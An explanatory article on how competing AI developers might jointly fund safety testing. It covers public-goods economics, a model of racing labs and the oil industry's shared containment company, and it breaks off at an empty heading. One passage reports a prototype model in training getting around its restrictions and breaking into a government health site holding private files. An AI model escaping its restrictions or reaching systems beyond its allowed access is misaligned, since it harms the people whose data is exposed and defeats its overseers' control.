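# Shared safety testing funded by competing companies

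## What competing firms share when they test together

In shared safety testing, competing companies jointly pay to find out whether their products are dangerous. Makers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to consider it, partly because each now does much of the same testing alone.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each test whether their new models could help someone build a biological weapon. They need the same few biosecurity specialists to do it, and each reports the result on its own scale, so nobody can tell from the labels which model would help an attacker most. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that introduces a set of biosecurity test prompts, records where the three companies stood in mid-2026. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 protections equivalent to level 3 on its safety scale, and judged that the model stayed below its "CB-2" threshold, which concerns help to experts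 who seek novel weapons. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its "Critical Capability Level", though the model did reach an earlier alert threshold.

Shared testing infrastructure is the facilities, computing power, test methods, data and expert staff that several competing firms pay for and use to test their products for safety. In AI, these tests are called safety evaluations, and they check in a structured way whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. They mainly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the best. A developer can run the evaluations itself or bring in a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests its models or checks its safety practices.

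### Why one firm's failure costs its rivals

Firms have a reason to pool their safety testing when they face a common safety risk, meaning that one firm's failure also hurts its competitors and the public. The damage may be physical harm, lost public trust, or regulation that falls on every firm.

The simplest thing competing firms share is the risk of physical harm. A pathogen made with one company's model could infect the staff and customers of all the others. A careful company cannot prevent this by itself, because a person whom its chatbot refuses can try another company's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common limits on dangerous capabilities, points out that a developer's safeguards are less effective if other companies lack comparable ones.

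Events in Australia in 2026 illustrate the loss of trust and the regulation that can follow a safety failure. In June, a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, got around its restrictions and broke into a part of a government health-statistics site that held private files. OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator, compulsory reporting of security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). According to the law firm Piper Alderman, the duties would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country (*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026), so a failure at OpenAI that injured nobody could still become expensive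 for its rivals. The break-in was probably not the only cause, since Anthropic and others had also had hacking incidents. The government has not yet published a draft law.

American companies had a similar experience that summer. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), fears about cyberattacks twice led US officials to improvise regulation, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. About a month after the government shut down Fable 5, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed a rival's plan for a joint testing body within a day of its publication. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* links the endorsements to the shutdown.

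### What firms can pool, and what is costly to duplicate

| Resource | What it does in AI testing | If every firm has its own |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites | Supply questions or tasks, with a method of scoring | Each firm pays to write them, and the scores do not compare |
| Secure computing | Runs unreleased models without leaking them | Some duplication, but each test uses machine time whoever owns the machines |
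| Expert staff | Design tests, run them and interpret the results | Firms bid for the same few people |
| Biological laboratories | Show whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work | Each firm repeats a large fixed cost |
| Isolated networks | Give a model dummy systems to attack, with no route to real ones | Each firm builds and maintains its own targets |
| Incident data | Record failures and near misses | No firm can produce its rivals' records |

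In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. For eight weeks they attempted laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. Those with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks from end to end. This surprised many experts, because models had already beaten virologists on written tests, and it suggests that written tests can't replace laboratory trials.

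The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to an organiser's account published by the evaluation non-profit METR (2026). Most of that cost was fixed, because adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are in place. If *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the cost of adding one model and *n* the number of firms, separate trials cost *n*(*F* + *c*) and a joint trial costs *F* + *nc*, so pooling saves (*n* − 1)*F*. For three firms and a fixed cost close to the full $1.9 million, the saving approaches $3.8 million.

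That is not much money for a frontier developer, and the organiser thinks skilled people, especially those who can run operations, are scarcer than funds. Time is also short, because companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. The account therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, each covering several models, and mentions pooled company contributions as one way to fund them. The 2025 trial already had some of these features. Its participants could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works to advance safety research and information sharing.

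Test suites are expensive to write, but a second user can run one for little more than the cost of computing. According to METR, one virology test cost about $0.4 million and a broader biology suite cost $2.9 million. Outside groups already supply such suites. Philanthropic funders helped fund *ABC-Bench* (2026), a suite of biological tasks for AI agents, and major AI firms use it before releasing models. However, new models tend to master a benchmark within months, and somebody then has to pay for the next one.

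Competing firms that share test questions must also score the answers the same way for their results to be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's tests of its own model. The software told the model to answer in a format that included a dollar sign, which the developer had to remove before scoring to avoid underestimating the model. On three of the suites, the developer also counted any refusal as a wrong answer, so the scores did not distinguish a model that declined to help from one that did not know how. A rival that made either choice differently would get a different score from the same questions.

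Broader assumptions, such as who the attacker is, matter too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that when evaluators imagine different attackers, with different skills and resources, their results stop being comparable in ways that are hard to see. A common framework could constrain companies that have good reasons to worry about different attackers, so it seems fair to make the framework a minimum and let each company run whatever further tests it thinks necessary.

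There are fewer public figures for the other resources. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that shared computing would help smaller developers in particular and would keep safety work from losing computing time when machines are scarce. The Australian break-in, in which a model under development reached a real government system, is a strong reason to use isolated networks, even without figures for their cost. Incident data is the only resource that a company cannot duplicate with money, because it can learn from a rival's near miss only if the rival reports it.

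### Testing, standards, audits and slowing down

Paying for tests, setting standards, auditing practices and agreeing to slow down are different policies, though public debate often treats them as one. Suppose several developers pay for a common virology test. Running it on a model produces only a score. Someone must still decide which score is too high and what a developer must do if its model reaches that score, and that decision is a standard. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the test as it claimed and put the required protections in place. An agreement to slow down, or pacing, commits developers to delay training or release.

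Audits cover much more than the model. Brundage and his co-authors define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party, with deep and secure access to non-public information, rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit includes the company's information security, its internal use of its models and how it makes safety decisions. A developer could do well on every shared test and still fail an audit because its model is easy to steal.

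A test result can prompt competitors to slow development together, but doing so requires a further agreement. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which developers first evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails stops training it and holds back similar models. Other developers are then told of the result and pause related work. Competitors could adopt the evaluations and reject the rest. The distinction also matters legally. Felstead warns that US courts might treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output, which they usually condemn.

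Actual proposals mix these functions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a body that would screen advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, would set standards for testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, either before the US Congress or in draft, that would combine government evaluations with the power to block dangerous models.

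Other efforts have only one function, or nearly so. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. That promise does not require them to share any tests. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards but does not seek to impose requirements. An executive who endorses "independent testing" may mean any of these.

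### The main forms of arrangement

Firms that want to share the cost of testing can organise it in several ways.

- A joint grant fund collects money and pays outside researchers, as the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* does with more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropies.
- A jointly owned facility belongs to the firms that use it. Three developers might, for instance, build one biological laboratory and book it in turn.
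- Reciprocal testing needs no new organisation. In 2025, as Felstead describes, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own evaluations on the other's public models.
- A levy-funded body lives on charges to the industry. Hassabis took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe as an industry-funded organisation that oversees US brokers under the supervision of a federal agency.
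- A public laboratory belongs to the state, and companies contribute to its work. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The companies in the last example supply model access, which is an in-kind contribution. Such contributions can also be computing power, staff or data, but not money. A self-regulatory organisation, such as FINRA, is a body that an industry runs or funds. It sets rules for its members and may enforce them. The forms can also overlap. A levy could pay for a laboratory, and a grant fund could pay for test suites that a public laboratory runs.

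### Who can benefit without paying

These arrangements differ in whether they can exclude firms that do not contribute. A public good can benefit everyone at once, and nobody can exclude those who do not pay. A test suite on an open website comes close, because one developer's use leaves it intact for the next. Members can share a club good but exclude outsiders, as with a members-only laboratory or a confidential store of incident reports. Whether a test is open to everyone is partly a matter of choice. *ABC-Bench*, for example, was published without the prompt for one task, on evading the screening of DNA orders, because of the danger of misuse.

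Free riding means benefiting from something that others pay for while contributing little or nothing. A members-only laboratory can refuse to test an outsider's model, but the outsider can still benefit from the tests it runs for members. If those tests prevent an accident that would have led to new rules for every developer, a firm that paid nothing avoids those rules too.

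## Why each firm tends to pay too little

A small model illustrates how much free riding can cost. Suppose three firms can each pay into a common fund that spends a total of *G* million dollars on safety testing. Each firm gains *a*√*G* million dollars because the testing prevents accidents and the regulation that would follow them. The number *a* measures how much a firm has at stake. The square root represents diminishing returns, since spending must quadruple to double the benefit. A firm's net gain is *a*√*G* minus its own contribution.

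### Three firms and one fund

Let *a* be 20 for all three firms. A firm will contribute another million only if it gets at least a million back. Another million brings it *a*/(2√*G*), or 10/√*G* here. That is more than a million while *G* is below 100 and less once *G* is above 100, so contributions stop at a total of 100. The firms could split that total in any way. A single firm with no partners would also have spent 100, so the other two firms benefit without adding to the total.

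One more million brings the three firms a combined 30/√*G* million, so they should keep spending until *G* reaches 900, where that return falls to one million. Their combined net gain is 500 when they spend 100 (benefits of 600 minus the 100 spent) and 900 when they spend 900. If they split the bill evenly, each firm would gain 300 from the larger fund, compared with about 167 from the smaller one. All three would prefer the larger fund, but each would be tempted to cut its own payment, because the last million it pays returns only a third of a million to it. They would need a binding arrangement, such as a levy or pledges that each depend on the others.

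The size of the shortfall depends on the assumption that benefits grow with the square root of spending. If they grew with the fourth root, and so levelled off faster, voluntary payments would reach about 23 percent of the joint optimum instead of 11 percent. The total of 900 is best only for the firms, because it leaves out what people outside the industry gain from fewer accidents, which no firm counts. If the public's gain were as large as the three firms' combined, the best total would be 3,600.

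Real developers differ in how much they have at stake. Suppose one large firm has *a* = 20 and two small firms have *a* = 10 each. A small firm would pay only until the total reached 25, while the large firm would continue until it reached 100. The large firm therefore pays all 100, and the small firms have no reason to add anything. The total is then 100, compared with a joint optimum of 400. Each firm ends up with a net gain of 100, although the large firm benefits twice as much from the testing as either small firm.

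The economist Mancur Olson made this pattern famous. In his economics dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) calls it the "exploitation of the great by the small". The phrase describes a mismatch between benefits and payments, not necessarily bad behaviour.

The large firm could threaten to pay nothing. If the small firms believed it, they would pay a total of 25, and the large firm's net gain would be 100, the same as when it paid for everything. But once the small firms had paid, the large firm could raise its net gain to 125 by adding 75. The small firms can work this out, so they have good reason to ignore the threat.

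Here, "large" describes a firm's stake in avoiding an accident, which may differ from its revenue. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so insolvency limits its losses. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.) A start-up with a capable model and few assets could cause as much harm as a rich developer and still have less reason to contribute.

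Firms also can't buy part of a laboratory trial, and the 2025 trial with novices cost $1.9 million. If each of three firms valued the results at $1 million, none would pay for the trial alone, even though the results would be worth $3 million to them together. But the sum is small enough that one firm might well pay for everybody, so the model probably fits large and recurring costs better than a single cheap study.

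A developer has private reasons to test its models, such as fixing faults before customers find them, and it will pay for that testing whatever its rivals do. The argument that firms tend to pay too little therefore applies only to testing whose benefits go mostly to others.

### When the least careful firm sets the level

A million dollars is worth the same to the fund whichever firm gives it. Safeguards inside companies work differently, because if one company refuses an attacker, the attacker can turn to a less careful developer.

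Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed this as the weakest-link case, in which everybody gets only the lowest level of protection that any member provides. In a correction, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the rule as *X* = min *x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is member *i*'s contribution and *X* is what the whole group gets.

Suppose each of the three firms now gains 20√*X*, where *X* is the lowest amount any of them spends. A firm that spends more than the others wastes the extra money, while one that spends less lowers everyone's protection, including its own. Each firm is therefore willing to match the others up to 100, the level it would choose for itself. If all three spend 100, they reach the joint optimum without any agreement to share costs.

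With unequal stakes, the two small firms stop at 25 and the large firm has no reason to go further alone, so all three fall short of the joint optimum of about 44 each. The shortfall is still smaller than in the fund, which fits Hirshleifer's general finding that underprovision is milder under the weakest-link rule. But the large firm can no longer make up for the small firms' lack of interest by spending more on its own safeguards.

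| How spending combines | Stakes (*a*) | Voluntary spending | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments add up | 20, 20, 20 | 100 in total | 900 in total |
| All payments add up | 20, 10, 10 | 100 in total | 400 in total |
| Only the lowest counts | 20, 20, 20 | Up to 100 each | 100 each |
| Only the lowest counts | 20, 10, 10 | Up to 25 each | About 44 each |

The words "up to" in the table matter because each firm's spending depends on what it expects the others to spend. If each firm expects the others to spend 10, it will spend 10 too, and no firm can improve matters alone. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied a version in which participants know their own costs but not each other's. They also found more than one stable outcome, and even the best one was inefficient. Developers are in a similar position when they do not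 know what a rival's safeguards cost or how extensive the rival plans to make them.

Hirshleifer also considered the opposite case, best-shot, in which only the largest contribution counts, and found that underprovision gets worse. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments and found, as the theory predicts, that free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under best-shot. They also noted that people generally free ride far less than traditional theory implies, so the numbers in the table may be too pessimistic. But companies with shareholders might be less generous than people in an experiment.

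Shared safety testing seems to include both best-shot and weakest-link goods. Writing a test is close to best-shot, because once somebody has produced a good virology test, a worse one adds little. Running the test at every developer and acting on the results is closer to weakest-link. If so, firms have the least incentive to pay for test methods, which are also the easiest part to share.

The weakest-link rule is too strong in one respect. The lowest level of care does not decide everything, because a careless developer with a limited model may do less harm than a fairly careful one with a powerful model. But the rule does explain why outsiders matter. If one capable developer stays out of the arrangement and takes no precautions, the members' own spending protects them much less.

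### When one firm's precautions lose value

In an intermediate case, a firm's precautions protect it from its own mistakes but not from its rivals'. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses the example of airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to check bags transferred from another airline's flight.

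In the two-airline example that Kunreuther and Heal work through, an airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of losing its own plane to a bomb it has loaded. It also has a 10 percent chance of passing on a bomb that destroys the other airline's plane. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. (The probabilities are far higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

If the other airline screens, screening costs 185 and prevents an expected loss of 200, so it is worth doing. If the other airline does not screen, an airline that screens pays 185 and still faces an expected loss of 100 from transferred bags, for a total of 285. An airline that does not screen faces an expected loss of 280, so it is better off not screening. Screening is worth 180 in this case rather than 200, because a bomb transferred from the other airline would sometimes have destroyed the plane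 anyway, and Kunreuther and Heal assume that two explosions are no worse than one.

There are therefore two stable outcomes. Either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, at an expected cost of 280 each. They can get stuck in the worse outcome even though each would screen if it were sure the other would.

The airlines' problem differs from the fund's. A firm has a reason to pay less into the fund when its rivals pay more, whereas an airline has a reason to start screening when the other airline does. Reliable information about what the other is doing might be enough to get both to screen, but only if screening costs between 180 and 200. Below 180, each airline would screen regardless. Between 200 and 280, neither would screen even if the other did, although both would be better off if both screened, so they would need an agreement they could enforce.

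The problem may be harder in AI than in airline security, because a bomb explodes only once, while the consequences of a model failure can spread to everyone. Kunreuther and Heal give a formula for computer networks, where one infected machine can damage all the others. Under that formula, with the same probabilities as above, a precaution worth 180 to a firm with one careless partner is worth 162 with two and about 77 with nine. The precaution's value approaches zero as the number of careless partners grows.

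*Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that, in some conditions, a limited coalition that takes precautions can lead everyone else to do the same, and that the smallest such coalition is also the cheapest. A few leading AI developers might be able to bring in the rest this way, though nobody appears to know how many it would take.

An airline association could also press other airlines to join. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that its members could refuse bags from airlines that do not screen them. AI developers cannot apply this kind of pressure, because a company cannot avoid exposure to a pathogen that someone made with a rival's model.

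### When findings leak to rivals

Firms also have less reason to pay for knowledge that their competitors can use for free. Trout argues that AI safety research has high upfront costs and considerable spillovers, and therefore expects developers to do too little of it. A well-known argument in economics is that cooperation can help.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete in the market. Research lowers the cost of making each unit of the product. If a firm's research cuts its own unit cost by one dollar, it also cuts its rival's by β dollars, where β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much leaks. The firms either choose their research separately or choose it together to maximise their combined profit. They remain competitors in the market in both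 cases.

A firm's research affects its rival in two ways. It lowers the rival's costs, which helps the rival, but it also makes the firm a stronger competitor, which hurts the rival. In the model, the net effect on the rival's output is proportional to 2β − 1, where β is the share of the benefit that leaks to the rival. Research therefore helps the rival on balance when β is above one half. A firm acting alone ignores that help and does less research than would be best for the two firms together, so cooperation raises research. If β is below one half, research harms the rival on balance, and firms that cooperate do less of it to avoid hurting each other.

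The amount of research each firm does is proportional to (2 − β)/[4.5*k* − (2 − β)(1 + β)] without cooperation and to (1 + β)/[4.5*k* − (1 + β)²] with it. Here *k* is the slope of the demand curve multiplied by a number for how quickly research becomes expensive. With *k* = 2, cooperation raises research by 78 percent if β is 0.8 and lowers it by 40 percent if β is 0.2.

Some of the assumptions suit safety testing. In a correction to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) observe that generic, early-stage research tends to leak more than applied development, and a method for testing biological knowledge is quite generic. Limiting the model to two firms also seems harmless, because they report that later work extended the results to a wide class of markets with few firms. The model assumes that the price falls in a straight line as output rises and that the cost of research grows with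 its square. These assumptions keep the algebra manageable and are not specific to any industry.

The assumption about production costs fits safety testing badly. A test lowers the chance of an accident, but it does not make a chatbot cheaper to run, and it may delay the product's release. When the firms share a safety risk, the lower chance of an accident helps the rival even if none of the findings leak. There is then no particular reason for the threshold to be one half, and cooperation might raise spending even when much less than half of the findings leak.

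Sometimes, however, safety is a selling point. If hospitals or banks prefer the developer with the best test record, each developer has a reason to outspend the others on testing, and a good record harms its rivals. That resembles the low-leakage case, in which firms spend less when they decide together. Competitors could then use a joint testing body to agree on a modest amount of testing. So the result supports pooling the costs of generic test methods, but gives little support to letting developers jointly decide how much each of them tests.

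### A reputation that rivals share

Even a firm that cares little about accidents elsewhere may care what customers and regulators think of its industry. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called this shared reputation a "reputation commons". *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) explains that the commons exists only when one firm's behaviour changes how observers judge the others. All the firms then depend on a reputation that any of them can damage.

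Regulators may also treat all the firms in an industry alike even when they know the firms differ. A common rule is easier to administer, and sometimes nobody can tell which firms were responsible for a problem. Barnett and King cite toxic waste dumps in the United States. The government could not determine which companies had contributed to them, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up.

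Some evidence suggests that one firm's error costs its rivals money. Barnett and King cite a study in which a drug recall by one company lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made the recall. Investors might have been reacting to the prospect of regulation or to a suspicion that other firms had the same fault, so these losses do not show that reputation alone caused them.

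Barnett and King also found that, in the US chemical industry, an accident at one company did more harm to others after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up a self-regulatory programme, which is encouraging for joint action. But they note that researchers had found no evidence that several important programmes of this kind made their members less harmful, even though firms in the industry benefited. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to look safe, and they may find a cheaper way to do that than improving safety.

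A shared reputation does not remove the temptation to free ride. A developer that spends money on the industry's reputation pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, as it does when it contributes to the testing fund. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which draws on the case of European chlorine producers, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a weak-link good. If that is right for AI, one reckless developer could undo much of what the others had paid for. Trout sees this kind of collective-action problem in AI, because an accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry.

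Shared tests could weaken this motive. If developers published comparable results, outsiders could more easily tell a careful company from a careless one, so they would be less likely to judge the others by an accident at one. Careful companies would like that, but companies with poor results, whose models most need testing, would have less reason to join.

### If testing leaves speed alone

The arguments so far concern how much firms spend on safety and leave out the possibility that developers respond to better safety by moving faster. Gan (2026) models that response in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

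The model covers three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so a lab that moves slowly is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and each month of lead improves a lab's odds of winning it.

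The main figures for racing are inputs to Gan's model. Gan took an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that labs in the model would choose exactly that share. The model calculates the effect of a common rule that sets the same share for all three labs, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. Under that rule, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent.

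Two forces account for the difference. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which is the free riding of the testing fund in another form. It also keeps the better odds of winning the prize. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a lab accepts it. For a racing lab the threshold is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the sensitivity of the prize to a head start, and *π* the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. The contest accounts for 7.5 points of that. Under the common rule the threshold is only the discount rate, 0.25 percent.

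Gan also calculated what happens if every lab must spend more on safety while remaining free to choose its speed.

| Arrangement in Gan's model | Share of computing for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race, 5% for safety | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Labs race, 10% for safety | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| Labs race, 25% for safety | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule share, 5% for safety | 35% at its rivals | 57% |
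| Common rule, 5% for safety | 0.06% | About 6% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points but leaves it above 50 percent. The same share under a common rule would lower the risk to 4.1 percent. The labs offset part of the extra safety by racing harder. In a related calculation, Gan made safety research more productive instead of giving it more computing power, and the faster race cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

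This second calculation probably fits a shared testing facility better, since the facility avoids duplicated work and gets more from the same experts. If Gan is roughly right, developers would turn a quarter to a third of the benefit into extra speed and the public would keep the rest. Such testing would be worth having, but it would not stop the race. Gan reaches the same conclusion about the audits in the White House accord. Testing would affect speed directly if a bad result could delay training or release.

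The response to the 25 percent safety share looks exaggerated. In that row, the labs use a quarter of their computing power for safety and three quarters for capability research, which leaves nothing for customers. No real company could do that for long. The labs in the model do it because they earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff.

The contest's importance also depends on the assumptions. Removing only the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, removing the contest closes 39 percent. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the two figures fall to 69 and 20 percent. If that chance is below about 11.8 percent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race, however strong the contest is. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates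 were 5 to 10 percent, but the surveys did not assume a full-speed takeoff, so their estimates should be lower than ones that did.

Spillovers that discourage research are harmful when the research is about safety, but they can be helpful when it is about making models more powerful. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out, could use whatever was published.

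Gan also holds each lab's research share constant for the whole takeoff, so a lab cannot speed up when it falls behind or slow down when it sees a warning. Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, and leaves out losses to people outside the labs when calculating the best common rule.

The model's most important omission for shared testing is that labs could learn from the results. Its labs already know how dangerous each level of capability is. Real developers disagree about this, and a credible joint test could change their minds. By the model's logic, labs that found the danger greater than they had thought would choose to go more slowly, even without a rule. A reassuring result would lead them to go faster.

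## How costs are divided and contributions secured

Developers that want a joint testing facility must agree on how much each will pay, and they need a way to stop a firm from leaving the others to pay its share.

### Three firms and a $300 million facility

Suppose a facility costs $300 million and is worth $160 million to each of three firms. Each firm gains $110 million from using it to find faults in its own models and $50 million from fewer accidents at its two rivals, or $25 million for each rival that uses the facility.

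A firm that built the facility alone and opened it to everyone would spend $300 million to gain $160 million, so no firm would do it. But the three firms would gain $480 million in total. If each paid $100 million, each would end up $60 million ahead.

If one firm refused to pay, the other two could still build the facility for $150 million each and let all three use it, which would leave those two $10 million ahead each. The firm that refused would get $160 million in benefits without paying, so each firm would rather be the one that refuses.

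The two members could respond by excluding the refuser from the facility. The refuser would still gain $50 million from fewer accidents at its rivals, which no membership rule can prevent, but it would lose the $110 million benefit of using the facility. Joining would have left it $60 million ahead, so it would be only $10 million better off as a member.

Exclusion also hurts the members. The refuser's models go untested, so each member loses the $25 million it would have gained from fewer accidents at that firm. Each member then gets $135 million in benefits for the $150 million it pays, which is worse than having no facility. Two firms that expected this would not build one. If they had already built it, each would gain $25 million by letting the refuser in free, so their threat to exclude it is not very convincing. The public, which the example leaves out, would also be exposed to untested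 models.

Charging outsiders a fee works better. An outsider would pay up to $110 million to use the facility, and at any fee above $100 million it would do better to join. At a fee of $105 million, all three firms test their models and the members share the income. Real firms, though, would not know each other's benefits well enough to set a fee within that narrow range.

| Arrangement | Net gain of each paying member ($ million) | Net gain of the firm that refuses to join ($ million) |
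|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | None | 0 |
| All three pay 100 | 60 | None refuses |
| Two pay 150 and the other firm uses it free | 10 | 160 |
| Two pay 150 and shut the other firm out | −15 | 50 |
| Two pay 150 and charge the other firm 105 | 62.5 | 55 |

### Pledges that depend on one another

Firms could also use an assurance contract, in which each of the three pledges $100 million on the condition that the other two pay as well, and gets its money back if they don't. No firm risks paying alone. If one refuses, there is no facility and it gets nothing, so refusing costs it $60 million, compared with $10 million under the threat of exclusion.

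The other two firms would still be $10 million ahead if they built the facility anyway, so a stubborn firm might refuse to contribute in the hope that they would. To deter this, the contract must stop the others from going ahead, or the facility must be too expensive for two firms. If it cost $330 million, two firms would each pay $165 million for a benefit of $160 million, and the refuser could not expect them to build.

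With ten firms, a contract that required all of them to sign would give each one a veto. Requiring only eight would remove the veto but let two firms benefit without paying. Pledges to build a facility do not cover the cost of running it, so the same problem can return when the members set the next budget.

### What the oil companies agreed after the Gulf spill

On 21 July 2010, ExxonMobil, Shell, Chevron and ConocoPhillips announced a joint system to contain any future blowout in deep water. BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico had blown out on 20 April and was not capped until 15 July. Each of the four companies would give $250 million, according to *Marine Well Containment Company* (Bud's Offshore Energy, 2010). That December they created the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), a non-profit that owns and maintains the system. MWCC is a precedent for sharing costs, but it pools emergency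 equipment rather than tests that could find faults before an accident.

Under the terms the sponsors presented in October 2010, each member would pay a pro rata share of development and operating costs (LSU Center for Energy Studies, *The Marine Well Containment System*, 2010). There were ten members by the end of March 2011. In *Marine Well Containment Company* (2011), Massey, the company's chief executive, described an investment of over $1 billion and said each member had an equal share and an equal vote. If the ten split $1 billion equally, each founder's bill would fall from $250 million to $100 million.

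Companies that did not join could still use the system. Massey (2011) testified to Congress in *Gulf of Mexico* that any operator in the Gulf could buy access for one well at a time. The October terms set separate fees for non-members based on how much they drilled. Like the outsider's fee in the example, these fees let members collect money from companies that did not want to own part of a containment system.

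The government also gave companies a strong reason to pay. In November 2010, the Interior Department (2010) announced that it would check whether each company seeking to drill in deep water had access to equipment that could contain a blowout. According to BSEE, the federal offshore safety regulator, operators had to demonstrate this access before they could get a drilling permit. The founders had announced their plan more than three months before the notice, but the government had already suspended deepwater drilling. In their October presentation, they described the system as a way to resume it.

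The permit rule prevented oil companies from drilling without access to containment equipment. An AI developer excluded from a testing club, however, could release its model untested. A club could exclude developers more safely if a law required test results before release.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported that many smaller oil producers worried about MWCC's cost and their access to it. Helix Energy Solutions, a contractor whose ships had helped control the Macondo blowout, offered a cheaper alternative. Kratz (2011), the head of Helix, testified in *Gulf of Mexico* that 23 companies had joined a cooperative built around Helix's equipment, and that regulators had granted six permits based on it. The cooperative's first system worked in water up to 5,600 feet deep, compared with 8,000 feet for MWCC's.

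The industry therefore paid for two systems. This caused some duplication but gave smaller companies an option they preferred and probably limited what MWCC could charge outsiders. Two rival AI testing clubs would have an extra disadvantage, because their results might not be comparable.

The commission worried more about what would happen once memories of the spill faded. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, the oil industry promised significant funds for research on spill response, partly through the non-profit Marine Spill Response Corporation, but soon forgot the promise. The commission warned that MWCC could become underfunded in the same way. MWCC has at least survived. AOG Digital's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project* reports that it has nine members, which do roughly 70 percent of the drilling in the deepwater Gulf, about the same proportion as in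 2011. The permit rule may be part of the reason, since members need the system every time they want to drill.

### Whom each formula favours

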